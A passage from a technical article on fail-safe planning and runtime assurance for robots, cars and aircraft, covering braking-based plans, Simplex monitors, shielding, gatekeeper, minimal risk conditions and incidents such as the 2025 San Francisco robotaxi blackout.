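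A six-joint arm using the method never crashed in tests. In simulation, the method also outperformed CHOMP, a planner that penalises collisions but does not rule them out. The tests used stationary obstacles.

Arms with more joints need a faster check. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints* (Michaux, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to estimate the distance between an obstacle and the space the arm will sweep through. Its plans also end with the arm at rest, but an error in the network's estimate could lead the planner to accept an unsafe plan.

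### Moving obstacles and fault

No planner can guarantee that a robot will avoid every collision with moving objects. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway, for example, cannot prevent another driver from hitting it. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues, 2019) therefore guarantees only that the robot is not at fault. It defines a robot as at fault only if it touches an obstacle while moving, so a stationary robot is never at fault, even if it has stopped in a cycle lane.

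Their version of RTD explicitly includes braking in every plan. With stationary obstacles, the robot only needs to know that a piece of ground is clear. If obstacles move, it also needs to know when the ground will be clear, so the planner has to check the timing of the stop.

The required sensor range also increases because the robot and an obstacle may be approaching each other, so the formula now uses the sum of their top speeds. If pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s and the delivery robot's plan lasts 0.9 s, including 0.4 s of braking, the robot needs to see (0.9 + 0.5) × (1.5 + 2) = 4.9 m ahead, plus an allowance for position errors.

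The planner checks each obstacle's predicted position at separate moments, so it also needs a margin for movement in between. With a margin of 10 cm, the robot and the pedestrian can safely move 20 cm relative to each other between checks. At a combined speed of 3.5 m/s, the checks must be no more than 0.057 s apart.

The researchers tested this version in 1,000 simulated trials with each of two robots, a Segway and a small electric vehicle. They compared it with a state lattice planner, which builds routes from a fixed set of manoeuvres and also ends each plan by braking. The speeds are averages over the trials in which both planners reached the goal.

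| Robot | Planner | At-fault collisions | Reached the goal | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segway | RTD | 0% | 100% | 1.17 m/s |
| Segway | State lattice | 7.6% | 92.4% | 1.37 m/s |
| Electric vehicle | RTD | 0% | 90.7% | 2.18 m/s |
| Electric vehicle | State lattice | 17.2% | 77.3% | 2.87 m/s |

RTD was 15% slower on the Segway and 24% slower on the electric vehicle. The state lattice planner's collision rates partly reflect its setup, because the researchers increased its safety margins only until it collided in fewer than 10% of Segway trials and 20% of vehicle trials. Larger margins might have prevented more collisions but would probably have slowed the planner down.

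In the hardware tests, the moving obstacles existed only in software. The tests therefore showed that real robots could follow the plans, but not that they could detect real pedestrians and predict their movements.

### Shifting the previous solution in model predictive control

Model predictive control plans a sequence of commands, applies the first one and then plans again. To ensure that a feasible sequence always exists, the designer requires each sequence to end in a terminal set, where a simple terminal controller can keep the machine indefinitely. For the delivery robot, the terminal set could contain the states in which it is at rest, and the terminal controller would keep it at rest.

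Suppose the current sequence is "drive, drive, brake, stand". After the robot carries out the first command, the controller removes it and adds another "stand" at the end, which gives "drive, brake, stand, stand". If the world has changed as predicted, this shifted sequence is still safe. The optimiser can then look for a better one, such as "drive, drive, brake, stand". When time runs out, the robot uses the best safe sequence found so far.

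The shifted sequence takes almost no time to produce, so the controller, unlike ARA*, has an answer from the start.

*Suboptimal Model Predictive Control* (Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings, 1999) showed that a model predictive controller can stay stable without ever finding the best sequence of control inputs. It needs a feasible sequence whose objective value falls by enough at each step.

In the pavement example, where x′ = 1.2x + u, let the cost be the sum of all future squared errors and the terminal controller be u = −0.9x. Starting from x = 1, the cost of following the terminal controller is 1 / (1 − 0.3²) = 1.10. After one step, x is 0.3 and the remaining cost is 0.10. The cost has fallen by 1, the squared error at the step just completed. If the controller accepts a new sequence only when its cost is no higher than the shifted sequence's, the cost keeps falling and x approaches zero,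 even if the optimiser never finds an improvement.

This argument assumes an accurate model, so the designer has to leave room for disturbances such as a bump from a passer-by.

### Fail-safe plans for road vehicles

Cars need far more room to stop. In *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model*, Vaskov, Sharma and colleagues (2019) applied RTD to a simulated passenger car that drove at up to 15 m/s on a two-lane road. The car avoided randomly placed stationary obstacles that it detected only once they were within sensor range.

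At motorway speeds, including the whole stop in every plan would make the plans very long. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs five seconds and 75 m to stop. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) therefore lets a plan end while the car is still moving, provided the car can brake from that state without a collision. The optimiser plans fewer seconds of driving, but the car still needs a clear stopping distance beyond the end of the plan.

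A planner that predicts other drivers' movements may have to revise its predictions while the car is following a plan. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a planner that learns online how a human-driven vehicle might move. For routine driving, the paper proves that a new plan will always exist, provided that the time between updates to the human-driven vehicle's reachable set is longer than the planning horizon. The proof no longer applies if the other driver suddenly behaves more aggressively and the planner updates its predictions sooner.

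Parked vehicles and buildings can also hide other road users. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the car can follow a plan that assumes a favourable outcome, but only if it also has a fallback that is safe for every movement by other road users that the model allows. If it finds no such plan, it carries out the fallback from the previous step. In practice, the model assumes that other road users obey certain traffic rules, so the fallback may not protect against someone who breaks them.

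The planner can also check for an escape route at several points along a plan. *SCRAMPPI* (Srirangam, Jung and colleagues, 2026) requires the robot to be able to reach a recovery target within a set time from each checked state. The method computes in advance which states allow this, or updates the result as the robot discovers its surroundings, so the planner doesn't need a separate search for each state. The planner runs 15 to 20 times per second, and the researchers tested it on a real mobile robot.

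### Slower robots and stuck robots

A robot that must always be able to stop has to slow down when it can't see far ahead. If the delivery robot moves at speed v and can see a distance D, it needs

2τv + v² / (2a) ≤ D,

where τ is the planning time and a is the braking rate. Near a corner where it can see only one metre, it can travel at no more than 0.89 m/s. If planning took 0.1 s instead of 0.5 s, the limit would be about 2.1 m/s, so the robot could keep its normal speed of 1.5 m/s. With this rule, a faster planner lets the robot move faster but is not needed to keep it safe.

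The guarantee also does not ensure that the robot reaches its goal. In one of Kousik and colleagues' simulations, the Segway stopped safely and its route planner sent it south, toward a gap the planner treated as passable. RTD could not find a safe path through the gap, and the planner kept choosing that route, so the robot stayed where it was.

A robot has more options once it has stopped. The simulated Segway turned on the spot before planning again. The real one switched to a reachable set for lower speeds, which let it pass through gaps that were too narrow at higher speeds. Vaskov and colleagues' electric vehicle could neither reverse nor turn on the spot, and obstacles sometimes trapped it.

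A designer can also give the planner more time while the robot is stationary, as long as nothing is approaching. If the robot still can't get through, the trajectory planner should report the gap as blocked so that the route planner can choose another route.

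## Handing control to a simpler controller and back

Some planners cannot end every plan in a checked stop. For example, a learned policy may return only one command at a time, so the robot has no plan left to follow if the next command is late. A designer can instead add a simpler controller that takes over while it can still prevent harm. Engineers call this runtime assurance.

### The Simplex architecture

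In 2001, Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches control between a high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one (Crenshaw, 2008). Engineers have to verify the monitor and the simple controller, but the high-performance controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind to keep it from hitting the ground. If a crash is imminent, the system levels the wings and pulls the aircraft up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives this fixed manoeuvre as an example of a safety controller.

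The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early because a moving machine needs time and room to recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule. The designer finds the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe, then shrinks that set by the furthest the state can move in one time step. The monitor switches as soon as the machine's state leaves the smaller set.

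### Watchdog timers

If the planner stops sending commands, the monitor has nothing to check. A watchdog timer covers this case by counting down and resetting each time the planner sends a new command. If the timer reaches zero, the simple controller takes over.

The robot keeps moving while the timer runs, so it needs a clear distance of

vt + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the timeout and a is its braking rate. At full speed, the delivery robot needs 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 m with a timeout of 0.1 s. If the designer allows 0.3 s so that brief delays don't stop the robot, it needs 0.75 m.

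Only a fresh, valid command should reset the timer. If a background process resets it to signal that the planner's program is running, the timer may never run out, even if the planner is stuck in a loop.

### Recoverable states

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways for a monitor to decide when to intervene. All three rely on a backup policy, such as braking, and a terminal set of safe states where that policy can keep the machine. The policy must also be able to bring the machine into this set from nearby states within a fixed time, without passing through an unsafe state.

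The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup policy can recover within the time limit. At full speed, the robot is in this set if it is at least 0.30 m from a wall. The time limit matters because a machine that is only guaranteed to recover eventually may do so too late. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing backup designs for setting no such limit.

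The filter-inactive set contains the states in which the monitor leaves the planner's command unchanged. If two monitors are equally safe, the one with the larger filter-inactive set interferes less.

### Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper

Model predictive shielding checks whether the machine could follow the planner for one more update interval and still recover:

1. It predicts the path the machine would take if it followed the planner for one interval and the backup policy after that.
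2. It checks that the whole path is safe and ends in the terminal set.
3. If the path passes, the planner stays in control. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over immediately.

The backup policy can still recover at that point because the previous check allowed for a switch then. This works only if the machine starts in a recoverable state.

Gatekeeper uses the same check but searches for the latest safe moment to switch:

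1. It tests several lengths of time for which the planner could stay in control, starting with the longest.
2. For each one, it predicts a path that follows the planner for that long and then the backup policy.
3. It stores the longest time that passes the check. If none passes, the backup policy takes over.

The planner stays in control while gatekeeper counts down the stored time, so gatekeeper does not have to repeat the search at every update.

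Shielding is a special case of gatekeeper that tests only one switching time, after one interval. If gatekeeper's search includes that time, it also finds any path that passes shielding's check. Gatekeeper then leaves the planner in control in every state where shielding does, and possibly in others.

### Backup control barrier functions

A backup control barrier function adjusts the planner's command instead of replacing it with the backup policy's. Let h be the smallest safety margin along the path that the backup policy would take from the current state. For a robot approaching a wall, this is the distance that would remain after braking. The method sends the command closest to the planner's that satisfies

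dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is, in the simplest case, a positive constant. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is close to zero. In practice, the software applies the condition at separate points along the backup path and at its end.

### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards a wall at 1.5 m/s, its planner keeps commanding that speed, and its monitor runs every 0.1 s. Shielding lets the robot continue as long as it has at least 0.45 m left, enough to drive for another 0.1 s and then stop. At the first check with less room, the robot brakes. It still has at least the 0.30 m it needs to stop, because it has moved only 0.15 m since it passed the previous check.

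With α = 3 per second, a backup control barrier function intervenes earlier. At full speed, the margin is the distance to the wall minus 0.30 m, and it shrinks at 1.5 m/s. The condition allows this only while three times the margin is at least 1.5 m/s, so the robot can hold full speed until it is 0.80 m from the wall. The robot then slows gradually. If it were still at full speed 0.55 m from the wall, it would have to brake at half strength so that the margin shrinks at only 0.75 m/s, which is three times the remaining 0.25 m.

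Gatekeeper would brake at the same point as shielding if it also tested switching times 0.1 s apart. If the robot cannot drive for another 0.1 s and still stop before the wall, it cannot drive for longer either.

The two methods differ when there is a stretch where the robot must not stop. Suppose a driveway begins 0.40 m ahead and is 1.20 m long, including an allowance for the robot's length, and the wall is 3.10 m ahead. Shielding predicts that the robot would stop after 0.45 m, just inside the driveway, so it brakes the robot immediately, stopping it 0.10 m before the driveway. Gatekeeper finds that the robot can drive for another 1.8 s and stop 3.00 m ahead, past the driveway but before the wall, so it leaves the planner in control.

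### Why these methods are cautious

All three methods count a plan as safe only if the backup manoeuvre would work, a limitation that Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". If the planner is about to turn the robot away from the wall, shielding may still make it brake because the robot couldn't stop in time if it switched to the backup policy after 0.1 s. Gatekeeper can allow the turn if it tests a later switch, but it too rejects a safe plan if none of the switching times it tests leads to a successful backup manoeuvre.

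Kim and colleagues compared the methods in two simulations. In the first, a robot had to travel along a corridor with a side pocket, while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy drove the robot to the pocket. In the second, a car drove in a clear highway lane, and its backup policy was to change lanes.

| Method | Planner in control, corridor | Reached the goal, corridor | Planner in control, highway | Average computing time, corridor |
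|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 ms |

In the corridor, the first two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket. On the highway, they caused unnecessary lane changes, although the car still reached its goal. Testing gatekeeper's switching times in parallel cut its computing time in the corridor to 1.3 ms. These figures are averages over only five trials per scenario.

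Gatekeeper also has to predict further ahead. In the corridor, it checked up to 10 s under the planner followed by 12 s under the backup policy, so the result could depend on where the obstacle would be 22 s later. Pedestrians' positions are much harder to predict that far ahead. If the search covers too short a period, gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding.

An incorrect prediction can also make the backup manoeuvre unsafe. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, simulated a four-legged robot near hazards such as a loose ceiling fixture. A backup control barrier function that used only the current positions of obstacles kept the robot safe in 43.3% of episodes. Adding predictions of how the obstacles would move raised this to 99.3%.

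### When the monitor is late

The monitor has to read the machine's state, predict the path, check it and send a command within each update. If updates are 100 ms apart and the monitor needs up to 10 ms for the check and 5 ms to send the command, the planner has to deliver its command within 85 ms.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that stays safe even if the monitor is late. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the planner's command and leaves the machine permanently safe, for example at rest. The monitor replaces its stored sequence only if the new one passes its check in time. If the new sequence fails, or the monitor runs out of time and aborts the check, the machine carries out the next command from the stored sequence.

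The proof of safety uses the same kind of induction as the proof for a stop built into each plan. It requires a correct monitor and a safe initial sequence, but neither controller needs to be correct. A controller might enter an infinite loop, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest limiting its running time and using a default sequence if it returns nothing.

In a simulation of the method, twelve robots started on a circle and swapped places with those opposite. The monitor rejected a proposed sequence ten times, but all the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the minimum of 1.7. In a simulation with three F-16s, an existing collision-avoidance system let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. With the new method, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500 feet.

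With seven robots and uncertain positions or movements, the prediction took about 2 ms or less on a laptop. Checking aircraft took longer. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so simulating fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 0.27 s for each simulated second. The controllers chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds, which would leave time to simulate only about seven seconds ahead.

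The robot also has to store the whole checked path, not just the switching time, so that it can follow the path without the planner if the planner fails. In the driveway example, gatekeeper allows the robot to drive for 1.8 s before braking. If the planner stopped responding after 0.5 s and the robot braked immediately, it would stop 1.05 m from where it started, in the middle of the driveway.

A crash of the operating system can disable the planner, the monitor and the simple controller together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware.

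Designers also need evidence that the monitor itself won't run late or crash. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) covers monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes on NASA drones. It describes a proof that their generated code was correct, along with randomised tests for crashes and for limits on time and memory use.

### Returning control to the planner

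If the monitor returns control to the planner as soon as a check passes, the machine may switch back and forth between the planner and the simpler controller. Suppose shielding makes the delivery robot brake 0.44 m from the wall. After 0.1 s, the robot is moving at 1.125 m/s and has 0.31 m left. It now needs only 0.28 m to hold that speed for another 0.1 s and then stop, so the planner regains control. At the next check, the robot has less than 0.20 m left and has to brake again.

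Mehmood and colleagues let control return as soon as a new sequence passes the check. This is safe because the monitor has checked every sequence it accepts, but it can make the machine move jerkily. With other monitors, repeated switching can also make the machine unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

A designer can prevent this with a minimum dwell time, during which the simple controller stays in control. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues used one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The learned controller could drive at up to 1 m/s and the simple controller at up to 0.5 m/s.

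The researchers simulated the simple controller from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. From the states they counted as recoverable, the robot strayed at most 0.681 m from the path. It could move 0.05 m between checks, so they lowered the switching limit to 0.631 m. The slowest recovery from the remaining states took 12.45 s, which they used as the dwell time.

They then tested the whole system in simulation, with 30 runs for each controller on each track. On a track with square corners, a deliberately undertrained controller strayed up to 2.753 m on its own and 0.936 m with Simplex. A fully trained controller strayed up to 1.375 m on its own and 0.708 m with Simplex. Simplex kept the robot within 1 m in both cases, but both deviations exceeded the predicted maximum of 0.681 m. The researchers attribute the excess to sharp corners that their analysis did not cover.

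Simplex also reduced the fully trained controller's average speed on this track from 0.730 to 0.492 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m during the dwell time, and the track's straight sections were 7.5 to 10 m long. One switch at each corner would therefore keep the simple controller running for most of the track. On a gently curved track, the average speed hardly changed.

The designer also has to decide who can authorise returning control to the planner. After one late plan, the monitor could return control automatically once the dwell time has passed and several new plans have arrived on time. If the planner has crashed, keeps missing deadlines or has failed for an unknown reason, a human operator should approve the return. The planner should not be able to authorise the return or reset the dwell time, because the fault that caused the switch may also affect those decisions.

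### A flight trial on a modified F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of runtime assurance on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024, with a human pilot trying to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

Their system blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

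command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant and h is again the smallest safety margin along the backup path. Far from a limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. At the edge of the recoverable set, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control. The pilot regains control gradually by steering away from the limit.

In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. In other tests, it stayed out of restricted airspace, even during a ten-minute test in which the pilot repeatedly tried to enter it. The researchers report that all 14 tests succeeded, but the aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by a fraction of a g. The software had limited the commanded force, and the aircraft's response overshot it.

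The aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre, and the system began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. A stronger backup response could reduce the bouncing but would give the pilot less control. Singletary runs a company that develops safety software for autonomous robots, so independent tests would be useful.

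The trial did not test what happens when a planner is late, because the pilot was always supplying commands. If a planner stopped sending commands, the system would have nothing to blend and would have to set λ to 1. The backup manoeuvre should still work then if the aircraft is in the recoverable set.

### Testing with a planner that fails on purpose

Engineers can test the switch by killing the planner, pausing it, overloading its processor or delaying its messages. They should also deliver an old plan after the simple controller has taken over, to check that the robot ignores it. They should cause these timing faults both at random moments and at the worst ones, such as when the robot is at full speed or halfway across a driveway.

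Ordinary operation may not reveal these faults. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used automated tests to find failures that occur when a drone changes flight mode. The drone's developers had found only one of these failures in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights. When the researchers repeated six of the tests on a real drone, most results matched the simulation, but one failure did not occur.

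For each test, engineers should record:

- the time from the last valid command to the first backup command
- the smallest distance to an obstacle or other limit
- whether the machine reached the terminal set, and how long it took
- how often control switched, and how long the simple controller was in charge
- the longest time the monitor took to complete a check

*Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of learned drone flight, reports similar data for its safety system, including the number of interventions per mission and how long each safety rule was active. It also reports that, in a typical mission, 95% of updates to the system's obstacle memory took no more than about 3 ms. To guarantee a hard deadline, engineers need to know how long the slowest updates took as well.

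Even a long series of successful tests leaves some uncertainty about how often the fallback fails. If it fails with probability p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. With no failures in 30 trials, the failure rate could still be about 10%. Reducing the bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Repeating the same test in the same place adds less evidence, because the trials are not independent.

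This bound applies only to cases in which the planner fails. If the planner stops responding once in 1,000 deliveries and the fallback fails in at most 1% of those cases, both fail in at most one in 100,000 deliveries. That estimate is reliable only if the test faults resemble those that occur in use. For example, a processor overload that delays the planner might also delay the monitor, and a test that only kills the planner would not reveal this.

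## Choosing the state in which the machine should end up

A simple controller that takes over from the planner needs a target state. For most ground vehicles, designers choose a stop. But a stopped vehicle can block an ambulance, so whether a state is safe depends on where the machine is, how long it stays there, and how many other machines fall back at the same time.

### The minimal risk condition

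Engineers of automated cars take much of their vocabulary from SAE International's standard J3016, which uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should end up in after a fallback. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which builds on the standard, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

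Under J3016, a vehicle may reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane or by moving out of traffic before it stops. At Level 3 of the standard's scale, a person in the driver's seat has to be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help.

One late plan doesn't always call for a minimal risk condition. Under California's definition, the fallback is for a failure that keeps the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis, or for when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. A car that misses one deadline and follows the rest of its old plan can continue the trip. The designer has to decide how many late plans in a row should end the trip.

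The definition also covers only the risk of a crash, so a car stopped at a junction may satisfy it while blocking a fire engine.

### Place, duration and numbers

Once a machine has stopped, it can either stay there or try to reach a better place. Let c be the harm it does per minute where it stands, c′ the harm per minute in the better place, T the time until someone moves or restarts it, and m the expected harm from the attempt to move. Staying is better if

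(c − c′)T < m.

Suppose the delivery robot stops in the middle of a pavement, where it does 0.5 points of harm per minute by making people walk round it. At the edge, it would do 0.1 points per minute. Moving there without its planner carries an expected harm of 2 points, so moving does less harm overall only if help takes more than 2 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 5 minutes to arrive. If an operator usually responds within a minute, the robot should stay where it is, but if help takes half an hour, it should move.

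On a crossing, standing still might do 10 points of harm per minute. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even time falls to about 12 seconds.

If many robots stop at once, each waits longer for help, so T rises. The harm per minute can also rise. A robot 0.6 m wide leaves 1.4 m free on a 2 m pavement, but two robots side by side leave only 0.8 m, which is too narrow for some wheelchair users.

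The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. In practice it can jump, for example when an ambulance arrives, so a designer should also work out the worst case for each place.

Three incidents with driverless taxis show how much these factors matter. They are evidence of what fallbacks do once they take over, but none is an established case of a planner exceeding its computing time.

### The San Francisco blackout

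On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it crosses. The assistant sends advice rather than driving the car, and the car then usually proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

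The car stays where it is until the remote assistant answers. Waiting is therefore its default action, and the assistant is part of the system that decides when it can move again.

In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes how this worked over the day. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to the depot more quickly. The same default action worked at noon but failed in the evening, when many more cars were using it at once.

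The figures from that day are easy to misread:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo's filing |
| Over 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed that day | Waymo's public statement |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo's filing |
| At least 63 | Cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand | City hearing, March 2026 |

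The figure for dark signals comes from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives the number of retrievals in its account of the hearing. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 cars were in the area, so that number must refer to stops, with an average of about 1.9 long stops per car.

Waymo says that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That fits the city's figure, since 63 of 1,593 is just under 4%. Most of these cars were therefore waiting to continue their trips. The total is not a count of blocked junctions because, according to Waymo, some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and staff also retrieved cars parked out of the way of traffic.

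Even so, at least three cars hindered the emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

### Why the backlog grew

To see how such a backlog can build up, suppose ten remote assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. They normally receive five a minute. If a blackout raises this to 30, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait 15 minutes.

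To keep up, the company would need more than 15 assistants or fewer requests. If the cars were notified of the blackout and needed confirmation at only one dark signal in five, requests would fall to six a minute and the ten assistants would clear the queue in about 21 minutes.

These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has per car. But the company's fixes follow the same reasoning. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can step in earlier.

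Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help if too few people were available, but they would not help a car that had lost its connection.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed hotline answers to first responders trying to move the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. A designer should therefore give the people who can override a fallback their own line, with staff who don't also handle requests from the cars.

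The order in which cars start moving can matter too. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who handles each car separately may answer one car's request by telling it to proceed while the car in front is still waiting for an answer.

### The Wuhan stoppage

In Wuhan, China, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in a single incident. If every car needs a visit, the size of the recovery team determines how long the last one stays in the road. Suppose a company has five crews, and each needs 20 minutes to reach a car and move it. A single stopped car would block the road for 20 minutes, but if 100 cars stopped at once, the last would block it for 400 minutes, or almost seven hours.

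Cars that run the same software and depend on the same network can all fail for the same reason. A designer who knows that one car in 10,000 stops on a given day can't conclude that a hundred will almost never stop together, because that would follow only if the failures were independent.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Moving out of traffic would have helped in San Francisco's blackout, but it can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a human-driven car there struck a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over, according to Occupy SF's *‘Stuck and Confused’ Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*.

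In a recall the following month, Cruise explained that its software had misread the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to leave the traffic lane after some collisions instead of staying still, and it did so with a person underneath it.

The harm from moving, m in the formula, depends on information the machine may not have. After any contact with a person or an unknown object, a car should stay still until there is good evidence that nobody is under or against it. If its sensors don't cover those areas, a person has to check. The car may block the road in the meantime, but that is usually much less harmful than driving over someone.

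### What regulators did in 2026

NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless systems on 8 July about what it called a clear pattern of interference with first responders. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". It planned to meet the developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns.

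The letter sets no particular safe state or time limit. California's rules are more specific. The state adopted them on 28 April, and the provisions on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main duties:

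- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- First responders must have access to a manual override.
- Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.
- The department can limit a company's fleet size, its area of operation, its speeds or the weather in which it drives.

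Police can also issue a notice to the company when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. This power applies from 1 July, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The 30-second limit would have applied to the emergency staff who waited on hold. It does not cover a car's own requests for confirmation, so a queue of waiting cars could still build up. The two-minute limit is the company's deadline for sending the order, and a car stuck at a junction may be unable to carry it out.

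Companies that want to run a commercial service must also explain their fallback in advance. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires them to describe how a car comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure, which includes moving a safe distance from active lanes as far as practicable. For cars without a driver, they must also describe what happens if the communication link fails or degrades, and what staff do once a car has reached a minimal risk condition. The safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, must give the average and maximum delay on the link to the remote assistant.

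A state bill, SB 1246, would also limit how long a car may block the way. According to the California State Assembly's summary, the company would have to move an obstructing car within five minutes if the car can still drive, or within 30 minutes if it needs a crew or a tow truck, with some exceptions. Such a limit puts an upper bound on T.

### Spacecraft safe mode

Some fallbacks are meant to preserve the machine itself. When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it typically enters safe mode. It stops its scientific work and most other optional activity, keeps its power supply and temperature within limits, and points an antenna towards Earth so that controllers can find out what went wrong. A spacecraft with solar panels also turns them towards the Sun.

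NASA's New Horizons probe switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its closest approach to Pluto. Unlike the road cases, this one began with an overloaded computer. The main computer was compressing stored data while saving the commands for the flyby, and could not do both at once. The probe restored contact with Earth after about 80 minutes.

Sending a message and getting a reply took about nine hours, so the probe had to remain stable without help for at least that long. Controllers diagnosed the fault and returned the probe to normal work on 7 July. The probe missed some observations, but this did not compromise any of its main scientific goals.

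For the days around the flyby, the team changed the fallback so that if the probe detected a fault, it would try to recover and then resume its programmed observations instead of waiting in safe mode. A few days of waiting did little harm in early July, but during the flyby the same wait would have defeated the mission's main purpose, because the probe could not turn round and try again.

Safe mode protects the spacecraft, and usually nobody is near enough to be harmed. The scientists who lose observations also benefit most from the spacecraft's survival, so they have good reason to accept the interruption. Controllers on the ground can end safe mode with a command.

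### A drone that returns home

Many drones fly home if they lose the radio link to their pilot. The drone stores a home point, usually the place where it took off. When the link fails, it typically waits briefly in case the signal returns, climbs to a preset height, flies back and lands.

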